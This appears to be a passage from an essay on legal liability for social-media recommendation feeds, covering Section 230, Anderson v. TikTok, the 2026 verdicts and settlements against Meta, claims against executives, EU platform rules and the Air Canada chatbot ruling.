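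The law professor Jack Balkin makes the deeper objection that algorithms maximise engagement because people programmed them to, for human purposes. Zhao replies that if "this is relevant to you" counted as a message, the designer of a plain chronological list could also claim to be sending it. Another law professor, Stuart Benjamin, compares feeds to cable television, whose operators choose channels partly by guessing what customers want. The Supreme Court has protected those choices. Zhao answers that a person choosing channels inevitably judges their content, whereas TikTok's engineers program the ranker only to find relevant videos.

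I think Zhao is right that a target such as watch time carries no message, at least none worth protecting, but Balkin is right that somebody chose the target. A factory that dumps waste in a river isn't expressing an opinion, yet its owners are still responsible for the pollution. So a court can consistently hold that a feed isn't TikTok's speech and that TikTok is responsible for how it works. The New York judge's remark about the user's choices needs some care for the same reason, since the teenager who chose to linger on videos about loneliness didn't choose to have that treated as a request for more.

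### Claiming the feed and disclaiming it

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A company sued by an injured user therefore has a reason to describe its feed as other people's videos, even though it has a reason to call the same feed its own expression when a state tries to regulate it.

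Nylah Anderson died at ten after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok for recommending a video of the challenge on Nylah's "For You" page. A trial court dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated much of it in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc*. The judges reasoned that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech, and that after *Moody* a curated feed is the platform's own speech. They suggested that they might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

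On this reasoning, First Amendment and Section 230 protections are inversely related, as the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* puts it. The more a feed counts as the company's speech, the less Section 230 protects the company. Many people will find this fair, since it stops TikTok from claiming the feed as its own speech in one case and attributing it to others in the next.

The companies and their defenders say a platform can make editorial choices and still be protected from liability for its users' posts. A newspaper's selection of readers' letters is its own, but each letter still belongs to the reader who wrote it. Newspapers can be liable for printing a defamatory letter. The digital-rights group EFF argues that Congress passed Section 230 to spare online platforms this kind of liability, so TikTok's editorial choices are no reason to take the protection away. Goldman (2024),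 in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, also rejects the ruling, and adds that the blackout challenge is older than TikTok.

The newspaper comparison shows that a selection and the things selected can be the work of different people, but Anderson's complaint was largely about the selection. If a newspaper had mailed a ten-year-old a letter about the blackout challenge because it expected her to be interested, the newspaper would have done something that the letter's author hadn't.

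*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) agrees that Section 230 doesn't block claims about TikTok's own design, but questions the court's First Amendment reasoning. McBrien's article from a few months earlier, *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024), argues that *Moody* protects only curation that enforces a platform's own guidelines. On that reading, the feed that recommended the video to Nylah may not have been TikTok's speech.

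Other appeals courts have since ruled for the platforms. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used Section 230 to reject a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims against several platforms over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects the platforms if they are passing on other people's content and the First Amendment protects them if they are speaking for themselves, a position it described as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". American courts therefore still disagree about whether recommending a video is the platform's own act.

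### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawyers for the young woman who sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles avoided much of this argument by suing over the design of the apps. The judge told the jurors to disregard the content she had watched and consider how the apps worked. In March 2026 the jurors found both companies negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. They also found the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages.

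In California law, "malice" includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so the jury's finding doesn't necessarily mean it thought Meta wanted to hurt her. The jury could also have based that finding on oppression or fraud instead. A company in California has to compensate people for the wrongs of its ordinary employees, but a jury can award punitive damages against it only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it.

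An individualist may welcome this rule because it ties the punishment to what particular senior people did, but may also find it odd that the company pays. Strudler opposes prosecuting companies but would let victims collect from their funds. Punitive damages are meant to punish as well as to compensate, so it isn't obvious that his argument covers them.

On 9 June the judge refused to order a new trial. According to Zhao, she rejected the companies' Section 230 defence because the verdict depended on design features rather than content. Both companies have said they plan to appeal, Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

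The companies have a serious argument that endless scroll wouldn't keep anyone awake if every video were a blank screen, so it is hard to see how the design could have harmed the plaintiff apart from the content. But she would probably have spent less of her night watching the same videos if the feed had stopped after twenty. A pub that keeps serving a man who can barely stand is still to blame, even though a brewery made the beer. If the appeal court agrees that companies can be responsible for design in this way, plaintiffs can keep suing over it without settling whose speech a feed is.

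The verdict is only weak evidence about what the feed itself pursued. The jurors had to decide whether the companies were careless and whether their carelessness harmed one person. They could answer yes either if the software was pursuing watch time or if nobody had thought hard enough about what it would do.

### Two cases in New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case brought by the state of New Mexico. According to Zhao, the jury found that Instagram had recommended the accounts of potential child abusers to minors. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) instead emphasizes that Meta misled people about how safe young users were. After a second phase of the case, the judge ordered Meta to introduce protections for teenagers in the state and to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers'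 mental health, bringing the total to $942 million.

The $25 billion penalty against Meta comes from a separate privacy case, which arose after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. In September 2026 jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. They counted one violation for every person in each statement's audience, for a total of more than 43 million. The judge calculated that, at up to $5,000 per violation, a penalty of over $219 billion was warranted, then reduced it to $25 billion. Meta's chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and predicted that the company would win on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

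The privacy case has little to do with feeds, but it shows a good deal about how courts treat a company's statements. The judge wrote that Facebook's deception was intentional and that its executives had consistently misled users. He treated the executives' statements as Facebook's promises, which fits Pettit's account of authorised spokespersons. An individualist can instead read the ruling as holding an employer liable for executives who misled people. The judge did not need to choose between these readings.

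### Settlements and the figures for them

In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with nearly all the states. News reports put the settlement at $12 billion, $17 billion or $18 billion. The figures differ because some leave out Texas, which made its own agreement, and some leave out money that Meta will pay only if its rivals make similar deals.

| | Firm commitment | Depends on rivals | Maximum |
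|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreement (47 states, Washington DC and three territories) | $12.19 billion | about $4.9 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Meta's own total, apparently including Texas | about $12.7 billion | about $5.3 billion | about $18 billion |

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives the maximum for the main agreement and puts the Texas deal at more than $1 billion. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives the guaranteed amount, and the rest of the maximum is conditional. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) gives Meta's own figures. If those figures include Texas, part of the Texas money must also be conditional. Meta is to pay over ten years, and *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay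 and Chan, 2026) compares the sum with the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the main agreement needed a judge's approval. It would limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Teenagers would also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor would check that Meta complied. JURIST notes that individuals and schools can still bring their own claims.

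How Meta carries out these terms could be better evidence of its values than the payment is. If Meta offers the unpersonalised feed on the first screen and keeps it there after use falls, that would suggest it accepts their aim, though the evidence would be ambiguous while an auditor is watching. If it hides the option in a menu, it may be doing only what the judge can enforce.

Ortutay and Chan report that the conditional money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and, between them, paying the same amount. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, worth $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Meta's condition makes sense if it fears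 that teenagers who reach their two-hour limit on Instagram will open TikTok. List's self-interested, calculating firm would behave this way, but so would a self-interested chief executive.

A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers known as S.J. and K.D.B., never reached opening statements. TikTok and YouTube had already settled. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with S.J. and then, on 30 October, with K.D.B. Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled with both on 2 November, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Morris cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Meta paid two teenagers $7 million in total.

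Later in November, YouTube reached an agreement in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion, according to NTV's *YouTube'dan öğrenci bağımlılığı davalarında 3 milyar dolarlık uzlaşma* (2026), a Turkish report that also relies on Bloomberg. Most of the districts and a judge would still have to accept the agreement. Other cases continue, including one that Rhode Island filed against TikTok on 23 November. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518* (2026) quotes the state's claim that TikTok knows its design harms children and keeps the design because revenue depends on engagement.

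A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more than the settlement. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) cites sources close to Meta who said it had settled for business reasons. It also notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Zuckerberg and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been expected to testify. The money may help the teenagers, but the public learns less about who knew what, the kind of information Facebook's leaked papers supplied.

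### Claims against executives

Some plaintiffs tried to hold Zuckerberg personally liable. Families in the federal litigation argued that he had ignored warnings about children's safety and concealed the risks. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these claims in two rulings, while the claims against Meta went ahead. She held that he had no personal duty to disclose what he knew about Meta's products, and that controlling a company doesn't by itself make someone liable for what it does. The families would have had to show that he personally directed or took part in the wrongdoing. New Mexico also named him as a defendant at first in its child-safety case, but he was no longer one when the case reached a jury.

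These rulings don't give executives immunity, because an executive who personally commits a fraud is still liable for it. But they do leave a gap in accountability of the sort that worries Velasquez. The Los Angeles jury could punish Meta only because of what senior people had done or approved, yet shareholders bear the cost of the award and none of those senior people has to pay any of it.

Shareholders can sometimes try to recover such costs. In July 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors settled a Delaware lawsuit in which investors wanted them to reimburse the company for more than $8 billion it had paid over privacy violations. The investors were suing on Meta's behalf, so the law treated Meta as the victim of the people who ran it, after regulators had treated it as the wrongdoer. This seems less strange if a company is distinct from its managers, but an individualist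 can describe it as some investors trying to get their money back.

### What EU law requires of providers

American courts mostly ask who should pay after someone has been hurt, while the EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on a platform's "provider", normally a company, before anyone has shown that a particular user was harmed. Every year, a provider with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks from the design of its recommender, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It also has to explain the main factors behind its recommendations, offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and pay for an independent audit.

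These duties would help with the video app whose two teams never compared results. The provider was supposed to bring such results together, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that no single employee knew both facts. The European Commission has made a similar preliminary finding that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks of its design.

The Act doesn't make providers automatically liable for everything users post. Compensation depends largely on other laws, including a new EU directive on defective products, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. Liability is strict, but a victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The maker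 of Matthias's lift therefore couldn't escape liability just by showing that the lift had taught itself where to wait. Courts have yet to decide whether a feed is defective because people find it hard to stop watching.

### Paying for software that might be an agent

In all these cases, the defendant was a company or a person, not a recommender algorithm, which has no money and no legal standing. The courts didn't have to decide whether algorithms are mere tools or whether companies are agents that can deserve blame. Meta can be sued because lawmakers gave corporations legal personality, and it can be negligent because rules of attribution treat some people's conduct as the company's. A judge can apply those rules just as easily whether they think companies are convenient fictions or agree with Pettit that they are real agents.

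Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its site.

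Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been an agent. The airline could also have been liable if an employee had given Moffatt the same wrong advice over the phone, so its liability doesn't show that the chatbot lacked agency.
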